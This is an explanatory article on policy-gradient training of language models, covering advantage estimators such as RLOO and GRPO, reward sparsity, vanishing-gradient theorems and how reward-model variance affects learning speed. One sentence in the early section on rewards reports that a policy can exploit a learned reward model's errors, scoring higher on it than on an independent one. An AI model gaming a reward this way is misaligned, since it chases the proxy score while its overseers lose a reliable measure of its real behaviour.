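# Reward sparsity and effective sample size in policy-gradient training of language models

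## How language models learn from sampled and scored answers

Policy-gradient training is a form of reinforcement learning that developers apply to a language model after it has learned to predict text. The model generates several answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure grades each one, and an optimizer changes the model's parameters to make the better answers more probable. Every training step needs freshly generated answers, but when all the answers to a prompt get the same score, the most common algorithms produce no update from them. *Reward sparsity* means that successful answers are rare, so most scores are zero. The *effective sample size* of a batch is the number of equally useful samples that would give an update as reliable as the actual batch. When rewards are sparse, it can be far smaller than the number of answers the model generated.

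A model may go through reinforcement learning several times. According to the RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model from June 2026, went through three specialist rounds of reinforcement learning, then supervised training on reasoning traces to combine the results, and then a final round of reinforcement learning.

### Policies, rollouts and rewards

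The language model being trained is called the *policy*. We write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, answers the prompt $x$ with the text $y$. The model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A *rollout* is one complete answer sampled from the policy, including any reasoning or tool use that precedes the final result. The $G$ rollouts the policy generates for one prompt in a training step form a *group*.

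Each rollout then receives a number, its *reward* $R(x,y)$. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, as a test case. The problem is to count the pairs of integers $x$ and $y$ between −100 and 100 for which $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$, and the correct answer is 117. A short program extracts the final answer from the rollout and returns 1 if it is 117 and 0 otherwise. This is a *verifiable reward*, a score from an automatic check. For code, the check usually runs tests.

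Many things people want from a language model have no such check, so developers use a learned reward model instead. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, describe the usual procedure. Human labelers rank several answers to the same prompt, typically between four and nine, and a separate model learns to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher score. This model outputs a graded score rather than a pass or fail, and training can exploit its errors. In an Anthropic experiment that Wang and colleagues recount, researchers split their preference data in half, trained one reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against the first. The two models' scores agreed early on, but at high rewards the first model scored the policy higher than the second did.

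The aim of training is to raise the *expected reward*, the average reward over prompts $x$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and over the policy's answers to them:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \sum_{y} R(x,y)\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Here $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of prompts in the dataset. When the reward is 1 or 0, the inner sum is the probability that the policy solves the prompt, called the *pass rate*, $p$. It depends on both the prompt and the policy, so the AIME problem has different pass rates for a small model, a large model, and the small model after a week of training. The pass rate can't be observed directly, but if $k$ of $G$ rollouts are correct, $k/G$ is an estimate of it, though a rough one when $G = 8$.

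### The policy gradient

To raise the expected reward, the optimizer needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters increases it fastest. For a single prompt, the expected reward is a sum over all possible answers, and only the probabilities in that sum depend on $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y) = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

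The number of possible answers is far too large to add up, and the right-hand side is not an average over the policy's own answers, so sampling a few of them does not estimate it either. The way out is an identity from elementary calculus, the *log-derivative trick*. Since the derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, one can replace $\nabla \pi$ by $\pi \nabla \log \pi$. The sum then becomes

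$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)],$$

which is an average over the policy's answers. Sampling now works. For each rollout, one computes the direction that makes that rollout more probable, multiplies it by the reward, and averages the results. Nothing in the recipe requires the reward to be differentiable, which is why a program that compares a string with "117" is good enough.

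This estimator is REINFORCE, which the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992. Its basic form is noisy. With rewards of 1 and 0, it reinforces every correct rollout and makes no update for wrong ones. If the rewards were 101 and 100 instead, it would strongly reinforce both, and only the small difference in strength would carry information about correctness.

The remedy is to subtract a *baseline* $b$ from the reward. As long as $b$ does not depend on the rollout it is subtracted from, the expected gradient stays the same, because the extra term averages to zero:

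$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\,[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their total cannot change.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, use a one-parameter model in which the effect of subtracting a baseline from the reward can be checked by hand. The parameter sets the pass rate $p$ through a logistic curve, so the gradient of the log-probability is $1-p$ for a correct answer and $-p$ for a wrong one. When $p = 1/4$ and there is no baseline, a correct answer contributes 3/4 to the gradient estimate and a wrong one 0, for an average of 3/16. With a baseline of 1/4, a correct answer contributes 9/16 and a wrong one 1/16. The average is still 3/16, but the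 variance falls from about 0.105 to 0.047. At $p = 3/4$, however, subtracting the mean reward raises the variance, while the average again stays the same.

### Four ways to compute the advantage

A rollout's *advantage* is its reward minus the baseline. The optimizer raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. The main algorithms differ in how they obtain the baseline and whether they rescale the advantage.

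For REINFORCE, a cheap choice is the moving average of all rewards so far in training, $A = R - b$. It takes no account of whether a prompt is easy or hard. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued for a baseline specific to the prompt, which Kool and colleagues had proposed in 2019. This is REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, or RLOO. Each rollout's baseline is the average reward of the other rollouts in its group:

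$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

Since rollout $i$ is not used in its own baseline, the proof above applies unchanged. Ahmadian and colleagues also treated the whole answer as one action, rather than each token as a separate decision, because the reward arrives only at the end. In their experiments with learned reward models, a simple REINFORCE-style estimator beat the more elaborate standard method of the time by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate.

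That standard method was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). It takes its baseline from a value model, a second network that predicts the eventual reward from a partial answer. The value model is usually about as large as the policy. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, say that it roughly doubles the memory and compute required and becomes unstable when rewards are sparse or binary.

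Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), to get rid of the value model. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_j R_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_j (R_j - \mu)^2}.$$

In GRPO, every token of a rollout gets the same advantage. The original experiment looks unlike most later uses. It sampled 64 rollouts per question, with a limit of 1,024 tokens each, and scored them with a learned reward model. The score of a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. DeepSeek-R1 made the pairing of GRPO with verifiable rewards famous in January 2025.

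Two months later Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed to drop the division. Their version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), uses

$$A_i^{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = R_i - \mu.$$

Including the rollout's own reward in the group mean $\mu$ only scales the advantage by a constant, even though it seems to break the condition on baselines. Let $b_i$ be the leave-one-out baseline. The rewards in the group add up to $R_i + (G-1)b_i$. Dividing this sum by $G$ gives $\mu$, so $R_i - \mu = \frac{G-1}{G}(R_i - b_i)$. Dr. GRPO's advantage is therefore RLOO's multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, and a slightly larger learning rate compensates for the difference.

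Because $\sigma$ differs from prompt to prompt, dividing by it changes the relative weight of prompts. Compared with Dr. GRPO, which omits this division, GRPO gives extra weight to prompts that the policy almost always solves or almost always fails. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), dividing by a very small $\sigma$ can also make gradients unstable. The experimental evidence against the division is weaker than the algebraic argument. Liu and colleagues found that Dr. GRPO kept wrong answers much shorter, but they had also removed a second division, by answer length, and that change more likely explains the result.

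GRPO kept two safeguards from the older methods, PPO's clipping and a KL penalty. Clipping uses the ratio of a token's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that generated the rollout. Once this ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, clipping removes the incentive to push it further. The KL penalty lowers the training objective as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues omit the penalty because it mainly served to keep the policy in the region where a learned reward model is accurate, and a rule-based check's accuracy is not limited to such a region.

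### How widely group-based methods are used

GRPO and its relatives dominate published work, according to descriptions from 2026. Bay and Yearick call GRPO the "workhorse" of training with verifiable rewards, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that it is "rapidly becoming the standard" for agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools. Wolfe writes in *GRPO++* that most open-source reasoning models were trained with it.

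These are experts' characterizations, not counts. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026) comes closer to a count. It covers the technical reports of 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters, the latest from June 2026, and records which of the methods common in seven open-source training frameworks each report names. Four reports name none of these methods, and the rest name only a few. A model whose report names none may still have used a method from the family, since DeepSeek-R1, one of the four, used GRPO. The frameworks adopted GSPO, a group-based successor to GRPO, within weeks of the paper that introduced it. All of this concerns open models and code, so it is weak evidence about the closed models of the largest American laboratories.

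### One group of eight

Suppose the policy answers the AIME problem eight times and three of the answers are 117. The rewards are three ones and five zeros, with mean $3/8 = 0.375$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{3 \times 5}/8 \approx 0.484$.

RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other seven rollouts from each rollout's reward. For a correct rollout, two of the other seven are correct, so its advantage is $1 - 2/7 \approx 0.714$. For a wrong rollout, three of the other seven are correct, so its advantage is $0 - 3/7 \approx -0.429$. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of all eight rollouts and divides by their standard deviation, so a correct rollout gets $(1 - 0.375)/0.484 \approx 1.291$ and a wrong one gets $(0 - 0.375)/0.484 \approx -0.775$.

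| Method | Each of the 3 correct rollouts | Each of the 5 wrong rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 1 | 0 |
| RLOO | 0.714 | −0.429 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.625 | −0.375 |
| GRPO | 1.291 | −0.775 |

In the last three rows, the positive advantages of the correct answers and the negative advantages of the wrong ones sum to zero. The effect of GRPO's division is clearer when only one of the eight answers is correct. Dr. GRPO gives that answer an advantage of 0.875, while GRPO gives it 2.65.

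Now suppose all eight answers are wrong. The mean is 0, every reward equals the mean, and Dr. GRPO's advantages are eight zeros. So are RLOO's, because the other seven rewards also average 0. GRPO's formula becomes zero divided by zero, which implementations treat as zero, commonly by adding a tiny constant to the denominator. Eight correct answers lead to the same place, with a mean of 1 and nothing above or below it. Such a *zero-variance group* costs as much to generate as any other, and the rewards in it move no parameter. An *informative group* has at least two different rewards. (A KL penalty, where there is one, still pulls the policy toward the reference model.)

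The advantages are zero because the baseline is computed from the group. REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline of, say, 0.4 would give each of eight failures an advantage of −0.4 and push down the probability of all of them. That update would be poorly aimed, since it contains no example of what to do instead.

When successes are rare enough, the choice of baseline hardly matters. Clay and colleagues trained models to produce a particular film quotation, with a reward of 1 for the exact words and 0 otherwise. Qwen2-7B already produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time, and it learned the task after about 40 steps without progress. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. The two models differ in more than their starting rates, so this comparison does not establish a threshold. The researchers got cleaner evidence by altering models beforehand. Models first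 given supervised training on the quotation learned quickly, while models trained to avoid it never produced it, so they received only zero rewards and did not improve.

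## Why reward spread within a prompt sets the size of the update

The size of the update from a prompt depends on the *reward spread*, the standard deviation of the rewards across the policy's answers to that prompt. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, the spread is zero and the parameters don't change. A group with one correct answer does produce an update, though usually a smaller one than a group with four. When rewards are 1 or 0, the update is exactly a power of the spread multiplied by a vector that points from the wrong answers toward the correct ones. Other bounded rewards have no such simple formula, but the spread still limits how large the gradient can be.

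### The gradient of the pass rate

Let $s(y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the *score vector* of an answer, the direction in parameter space that raises its log-probability fastest. (The name comes from statistics and has nothing to do with the reward.) Let $m_+$ be the average score vector of the policy's correct answers and $m_-$ that of its wrong ones. By the log-derivative trick, the gradient of the pass rate is the average of reward times score vector. Wrong answers have reward 0 and correct answers make up a share $p$ of the total, so

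$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p\, m_+.$$

The wrong answers seem to play no part here, but they do. The average score vector over all answers is zero, which is also why a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged:

$$p\, m_+ + (1-p)\, m_- = 0.$$

Now take the expression $p(1-p)(m_+ - m_-)$ and write it as $(1-p)\,p\,m_+ - p\,(1-p)\,m_-$. Replacing $(1-p)\,m_-$ by $-p\,m_+$ gives $(1-p)\,p\,m_+ + p \cdot p\,m_+$, which is just $p\,m_+$. Therefore

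$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p(1-p)\,(m_+ - m_-).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance, or squared spread, of a reward that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. It is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.0475 at 5%, and about 0.001 at 0.1%. In the one-parameter model of the previous section, the difference $m_+ - m_-$ is always 1, so at $p = 1/4$ the formula gives 3/16, as before.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. In a very large group that is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so one square root cancels. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, derive the resulting expected update:

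$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(m_+ - m_-).$$

This factor falls more slowly than $p(1-p)$ as a prompt becomes harder. At a pass rate of 5%, it is at 44% of its maximum and $p(1-p)$ is at 19%. Dividing by the spread therefore changes what training maximizes from the pass rate to the arcsine of its square root, as Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*

### The update from a sampled group

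In practice the optimizer has $k$ correct rollouts out of $G$ and does not know $p$. Let $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ be the average score vectors of the correct and wrong rollouts in the group. The mean reward is $k/G$. Without GRPO's division, each correct rollout has an advantage of $(G-k)/G$ and each wrong one $-k/G$. Averaging advantage times score vector over the group gives

$$\frac{1}{G}\left[k \cdot \frac{G-k}{G}\,\bar{s}_+ - (G-k) \cdot \frac{k}{G}\,\bar{s}_-\right] = \frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-).$$

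The standard deviation of the group's rewards is $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, so the factor in front is $\sigma^2$. GRPO divides every advantage by $\sigma$, which leaves a single power:

$$g_{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = \sigma^2\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad g_{\text{GRPO}} = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-).$$

Bay and Yearick call the GRPO version the *group-standard-deviation identity*. It is exact for any group size and any number of parameters. It applies to binary rewards and the first update after sampling, before clipping has any effect, and it leaves out the KL penalty.

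| Correct answers out of 8 | Factor with the division, $\sigma$ | Factor without it, $\sigma^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.433 | 0.188 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.484 | 0.234 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

These numbers are consistent with the earlier example, in which GRPO gave a lone correct answer among eight an advantage of 2.65. Each correct answer in an evenly split group gets an advantage of only 1, but there are four of them, so together they contribute 4/8, or 0.5, compared with 2.65/8, or 0.331, for the lone answer. GRPO reinforces a rare success strongly, but the group as a whole still gets a smaller factor than an evenly split group.

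The direction of the update is also less reliable with a single success, because $\bar{s}_+$ then reflects one answer's choice of words and any detours that didn't affect the result. With four successes, some of these incidental features average out.

### A bound for any bounded reward

Before GRPO existed, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, had proved a more general result. It applies to any reward between −1 and 1, including graded ones. Write $V(x;\theta)$ for the policy's expected reward on the prompt $x$. Then

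$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \le 6\, L\, \gamma \cdot \mathrm{STD}^{2/3},$$

where $\mathrm{STD}$ is the reward spread and $L$ is the length of the output in tokens. The constant $\gamma$ concerns the *logits*, the raw numbers that the softmax function turns into next-token probabilities. Their Jacobian is the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the parameters, and $\gamma$ is the largest norm of this matrix at any position in any answer. It caps how far a small parameter change can move the logits.

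The expected reward does not appear on the right-hand side. If all of a policy's answers to a prompt earn about 0.1, the gradient is close to zero even though a perfect answer would earn 1.

The proof splits the answers into two sets, according to whether their reward lies more than some distance $c$ from the average.

1. By Chebyshev's inequality, answers farther than $c$ from the average have a total probability of at most $\mathrm{STD}^2/c^2$. Each can contribute only a bounded amount, so together they add at most $4L\gamma\,\mathrm{STD}^2/c^2$ to the gradient.
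2. The remaining answers have nearly constant rewards. Like a baseline, a perfectly constant reward contributes nothing. Deviations of up to $c$ contribute at most $2L\gamma c$.
3. A small $c$ makes the contribution of the remaining answers small but weakens the limit on the distant ones. Choosing $c = \mathrm{STD}^{2/3}$ makes both terms proportional to $\mathrm{STD}^{2/3}$, with coefficients 4 and 2, which add up to 6.

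The exponent 2/3 comes from this method of proof, and a shorter argument gives a tighter bound. Subtracting the expected reward $V$ as a baseline makes the gradient the average of $(r - V)\,s(y)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its norm is at most the reward spread times the root-mean-square length of the score vectors. No score vector is longer than $2L\gamma$, so the gradient norm is at most $2L\gamma \cdot \mathrm{STD}$. This is never worse than the 2023 bound, because the spread cannot exceed 1 for rewards in this range. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) uses the linear form. *R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025) applies the same inequality to sampled groups. By its argument, if no score vector is longer than $B$, the average squared length of the undivided update is at most $p(1-p)(1-1/G)B^2$.

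For a binary reward and a pass rate of 0.1%, the 2023 theorem limits the gradient norm to about $0.6\,L\gamma$, the linear bound to $0.063\,L\gamma$, and the exact formula for binary rewards to $0.004\,L\gamma$. The theorem establishes that the gradient vanishes, but its bound is too loose to show how fast.

PPO maximizes a clipped objective instead of $V$ itself, so Razin and colleagues extended the result. They showed that the gradient of PPO's objective differs from that of $V$ by at most $12L\gamma/\delta$ times the total variation distance between the current policy and the one that generated the rollouts, where $\delta$ is the half-width of the clipping band. The two policies are the same at the start of each round of updates, so PPO's gradient obeys the original bound at that point. An analogous result holds for PPO with a KL penalty.

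*DGRO* (2025) considers rollouts from an older policy and bounds the policy-gradient term by the cube root of the reward variance under that policy, which is again the spread to the power 2/3. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), when the objective includes a KL penalty toward a reference model, the relevant spread is that of the reward minus the KL term. Identical rewards then no longer imply a zero gradient.

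### Why supervised finetuning escapes

Supervised finetuning trains a model to reproduce given answers. Suppose a prompt has a single correct answer $y^*$, which the policy produces with probability $p$. Reinforcement learning maximizes $p$, whose gradient is $p\,s(y^*)$, while supervised finetuning maximizes $\log p$, whose gradient is $s(y^*)$, without the factor $p$. If the policy produces the answer once in a million attempts, the supervised gradient is a million times larger than the reinforcement learning gradient.

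Razin and colleagues analyzed how this affects training time in a simplified setting, a linear classifier with mutually orthogonal inputs and a very small learning rate. For an input that the classifier gets wrong, with equal probability on all the wrong labels, they bounded the time until the correct label ranks first. This time grows at least in proportion to $1/\mathrm{STD}^2$ for reinforcement learning, and at most like $\ln(1/\mathrm{STD})$ for supervised finetuning. When the correct label's probability $p$ is small, $1/\mathrm{STD}^2$ is roughly proportional to $1/p$. Making the correct label ten times rarer therefore makes reinforcement learning take about ten times as long, but adds only a fixed amount of time to supervised finetuning.

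Supervised finetuning gets this advantage from the correct answer, which someone has to supply. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to recognize one.

### The experiments of 2023

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and T5-base, both very small models by current standards. The rewards were mostly graded measures of overlap with a reference text. For each dataset, they sampled training inputs, generated ten answers per input and estimated the mean and spread of the rewards.

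Three datasets had many inputs with a low reward spread and a low mean reward: NarrativeQA (questions about a passage), ToTTo (describing a table in one sentence) and CommonGen (writing a sentence from given words). This was often because the pretrained model continued the input text instead of doing the task, so all its answers were about equally bad.

The team then finetuned each model with PPO and, separately, with supervised learning. The table gives the average reward on the training inputs. The datasets use different reward measures, so rewards can be compared only within a row.

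| Dataset | Pretrained model | After PPO | After supervised finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.493 |
| ToTTo | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.305 |
| CommonGen | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.224 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.279 |
| IWSLT 2017 | 0.175 | 0.239 | 0.226 |
| DailyDialog | 0.191 | 0.224 | 0.189 |
| IMDB | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

PPO did worst relative to supervised finetuning on the three datasets with many low-spread inputs, and on NarrativeQA it brought no improvement. The pattern also appeared within datasets. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between an input's initial reward spread and the change in its mean reward was 0.48 under PPO and 0.05 under supervised finetuning. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, the correlation was 0.72 under both methods, because most low-spread inputs already had high rewards and neither method could raise them much.

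This comparison is confounded because supervised finetuning trains on the reference answers, while PPO has to find good answers by sampling and may never have sampled any. The researchers therefore built tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute the exact expected gradient. They pretrained image and text classifiers to treat several labels as correct for each example, then finetuned them to favor one. For 10% of the examples, the rewarded label was not among the pretraining labels, so the classifier rarely output it and nearly all its outputs received the same low reward.

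Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to raise the reward on these examples in a reasonable time. It had no trouble with the other 90%, and supervised finetuning quickly learned both kinds. Reinforcement learning got stuck in the same way when the researchers gave wrong labels a reward of 0.5, which made the expected reward fairly high at the start, so the failure did not depend on a low starting reward. This is the strongest evidence in the paper because the gradients were exact, which rules out poor sampling as the cause. Drawing more samples improves the estimate of the expected gradient without making that gradient larger.

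Adam, the optimizer used in the GRUE experiments, doesn't compensate for a prompt's small gradient because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch. If one prompt contributes a thousand times as much as another to the same parameter, it still does after rescaling. Adam would help the prompt with the smaller contribution only where that prompt depends on parameters that the other prompts barely affect. A higher learning rate has the same limitation. On NarrativeQA, the researchers tried learning rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times the default, three higher sampling temperatures and three strengths of entropy bonus, a term that rewards the policy for keeping its outputs varied. None of these nine runs beat the default PPO run's training reward of 0.101.

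A round of supervised finetuning before PPO raised the training reward to 0.537. Much less supervised training gave most of this benefit. On NarrativeQA, supervised training with 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual optimization steps let PPO reach 96% of the reward it reached after the full supervised phase. After the short phase, the model still performed well below the fully supervised one, but it had far fewer low-spread inputs than before, and PPO closed most of the remaining gap. The more recent film-quotation experiment in the previous section used the same remedy.

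Reinforcement learning now usually starts from models that can already follow instructions, so models should continue the input text much less often than they did in these results. A mathematics problem that the policy never solves also produces little or no reward spread, but for a different reason, and showing the model how to answer questions won't fix it.

### When rare successes carry larger score vectors

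The reward spread is only one factor in the gradient. The other, $m_+ - m_-$, depends on the prompt and the policy, as Mahrooghi and colleagues point out. It can grow as successes become rare.

Suppose an answer is correct only if the policy gets 100 independent steps right. Each step has the same probability of success, which is a logistic function of that step's own parameter. At a pass rate of 50%, each step succeeds 99.3% of the time, and $m_+ - m_-$ has length 0.14. At a pass rate of 1%, each step succeeds 95.5% of the time, and the length is 0.45. The length is greater at the lower pass rate because each correct step was less certain to begin with, so reinforcing it has more effect.

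Between these two pass rates, $p(1-p)$ falls by a factor of 25, but the gradient falls only by a factor of about 8. With GRPO's division and a very large group, the expected update falls by about a third. A prompt that the policy solves 1% of the time may therefore have a more useful gradient than its spread suggests, provided the group is large enough to contain a success. This compensation is limited because the length in the example can never exceed 10, so the gradient still goes to zero as the pass rate does.

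### Measurements on larger models

Wang, Gui and colleagues measured the relation directly, mostly by training Qwen2.5-3B on puzzles, navigation and other tasks, many of which take several turns. They sorted prompts by reward variance into six groups of equal size and measured the gradient from the task reward separately from the gradient of the regularizers (the KL penalty and the entropy bonus). The task gradient grew at each step from the lowest-variance group to the highest, as the theory predicts, while the regularizers' gradient was about the same in all six.

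When a prompt has almost no reward spread, the regularizers supply most of the update. They pull the policy toward the reference model or toward more varied text, regardless of the prompt. Wang, Gui and colleagues argue that this leads to *template collapse*, in which a model's reasoning still looks varied but hardly depends on the prompt.

One experiment left the prompts with the least reward variance out of each update. The average of the best success rates on four tasks rose in all nine text-only comparisons, by 0.8 to 6.9 percentage points, with models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Success fell on some individual tasks, including by 3 percentage points on a navigation game called FrozenLake under GRPO. The results support the practical importance of reward spread, but they support the explanation less clearly, because leaving out a prompt removes both its weak task gradient and its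 regularizer gradient.

Reward spread can also mislead in FrozenLake, a game where slippery ice can make the same move have different results. When the researchers varied how often moves were random, filtering by reward variance helped at rates up to 50%, but its advantage disappeared at 80% and above. At those higher rates, two runs can earn different rewards by luck, and the spread no longer reflects how well the policy acted. The formula's $\sigma$ is large, but the successful and failed rollouts do not differ consistently.

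Comparisons between different kinds of task are even less reliable. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train three models, with 3 or 7 billion parameters, on mixtures of tasks. They compared gradient norms with the average absolute advantage, which equals $2\sigma$ for binary rewards in a GRPO group. The two tended to rise together within a task, but the same average advantage came with very different gradient norms across tasks.

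Larger gradients also did not mean faster learning. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, basic arithmetic had squared gradient norms up to 33 times as large as those of the other two sets, but the model improved least on it in the second half of training. When they sampled tasks with larger gradients more often, average accuracy was lower than with uniform sampling in five of six comparisons, by as much as 3.7 points. Reward spread is therefore easier to justify as a way to choose among mathematics problems of one kind than as a way to divide training between mathematics and code.

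## Reward spread under learned and graded rewards

The pass rate determines the spread of right-or-wrong rewards, but not the spread of learned or partial-credit rewards. Two reward models can rank answers the same way and still produce spreads that differ by a factor of ten, so the choice of reward model affects how fast the policy can learn.

### Spread, accuracy and noise

Developers usually judge a reward model by its *accuracy*, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly by true quality. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose a policy gives four answers to a prompt, each with probability 25%, and three reward models score them. One of these, the wide model, gives each answer a score equal to its true quality.

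| Reward model | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 6 of 6 | 0.29 |
| Narrow | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 6 of 6 | 0.029 |
| Mistaken | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 of 6 | 0.29 |

The wide and narrow models rank the answers identically, but without GRPO's division by the reward standard deviation, the narrow model's gradient is a tenth as large. If the policy has a separate adjustable logit for each answer, the mistaken model at first raises the average true quality 4.7 times as fast as the narrow one. In the long run it does worse, because it leads the policy to answer B, with a quality of 0.60, while the narrow model leads it to answer A, with a quality of 0.90.

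Reward variance also differs from the variance of the gradient estimate, which measures how much the update would change if the policy sampled another group of answers. Sampling 64 answers instead of 8 cuts the variance of the estimate by a factor of eight and does not change the reward variance. Training benefits from a low-variance estimate, but it needs some reward variance to make progress.

### How low variance slows training

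Razin and a new group of coauthors extended the 2023 vanishing-gradient theorem to training time in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They asked how long training takes to raise the expected reward on a prompt by a given amount. Their lower bound is

$$t \;\ge\; C \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta(0)}(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where $r$ is the reward used in training and the average runs over the training prompts, with answers from the initial policy. A thousandfold reduction in average variance therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. The bound holds for gains in the true reward as well as in the reward used in training. The factor $C$ depends on the desired gain, the strength of the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and the largest Jacobian norm during training.

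The proof shows that when the reward variance is low, the higher-order derivatives are small as well as the gradient. This step is needed because a gradient that starts small could otherwise grow quickly once training begins. The result is only a lower bound on training time, so it doesn't imply that high variance makes training fast.

A second theorem compares two reward models. One ranks every pair of answers correctly but gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to produce. The other scores one good answer far above the rest and ranks every remaining pair incorrectly. With the perfectly accurate model, the policy can take arbitrarily long to achieve a given gain in true reward. With the inaccurate one, the time is at most proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is the initial probability of the good answer. Fast and slow reward models exist at almost every level of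 accuracy, so the theorem doesn't imply that accuracy is harmful.

The third result is that the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose there are two good answers and two reward models. The first model gives 1 to the first answer and −1 to everything else, and the second does the same for the second answer. A policy that often produces the first answer and almost never the second learns quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that often produces the second answer and almost never the first.

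All three results assume exact gradients and an infinitely small learning rate. The lower bound covers language models in general, but the two comparisons hold for *tabular* policies, which have a separate logit for every answer to every prompt. Training such a policy on one prompt doesn't change its answers to another, so these comparisons don't account for generalization between prompts.

### Experiments with learned reward models

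The researchers tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. They used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true reward in place of human judgment. They trained five reward models on preferences labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy's own answers rather than from UltraFeedback, an existing dataset. They made a sixth by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which preserves the ranking of answers to each prompt. The table lists three of the five trained models.

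| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Model trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Model trained on the dataset's answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, flattened on half of the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

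The researchers rescaled each reward to a standard deviation of 1 across 5,000 answers to 500 prompts, so the variances are comparable. The true reward's variance of 0.256 means that about a quarter of its variation was between answers to the same prompt. The rest was between prompts, and a prompt-specific baseline removes it.

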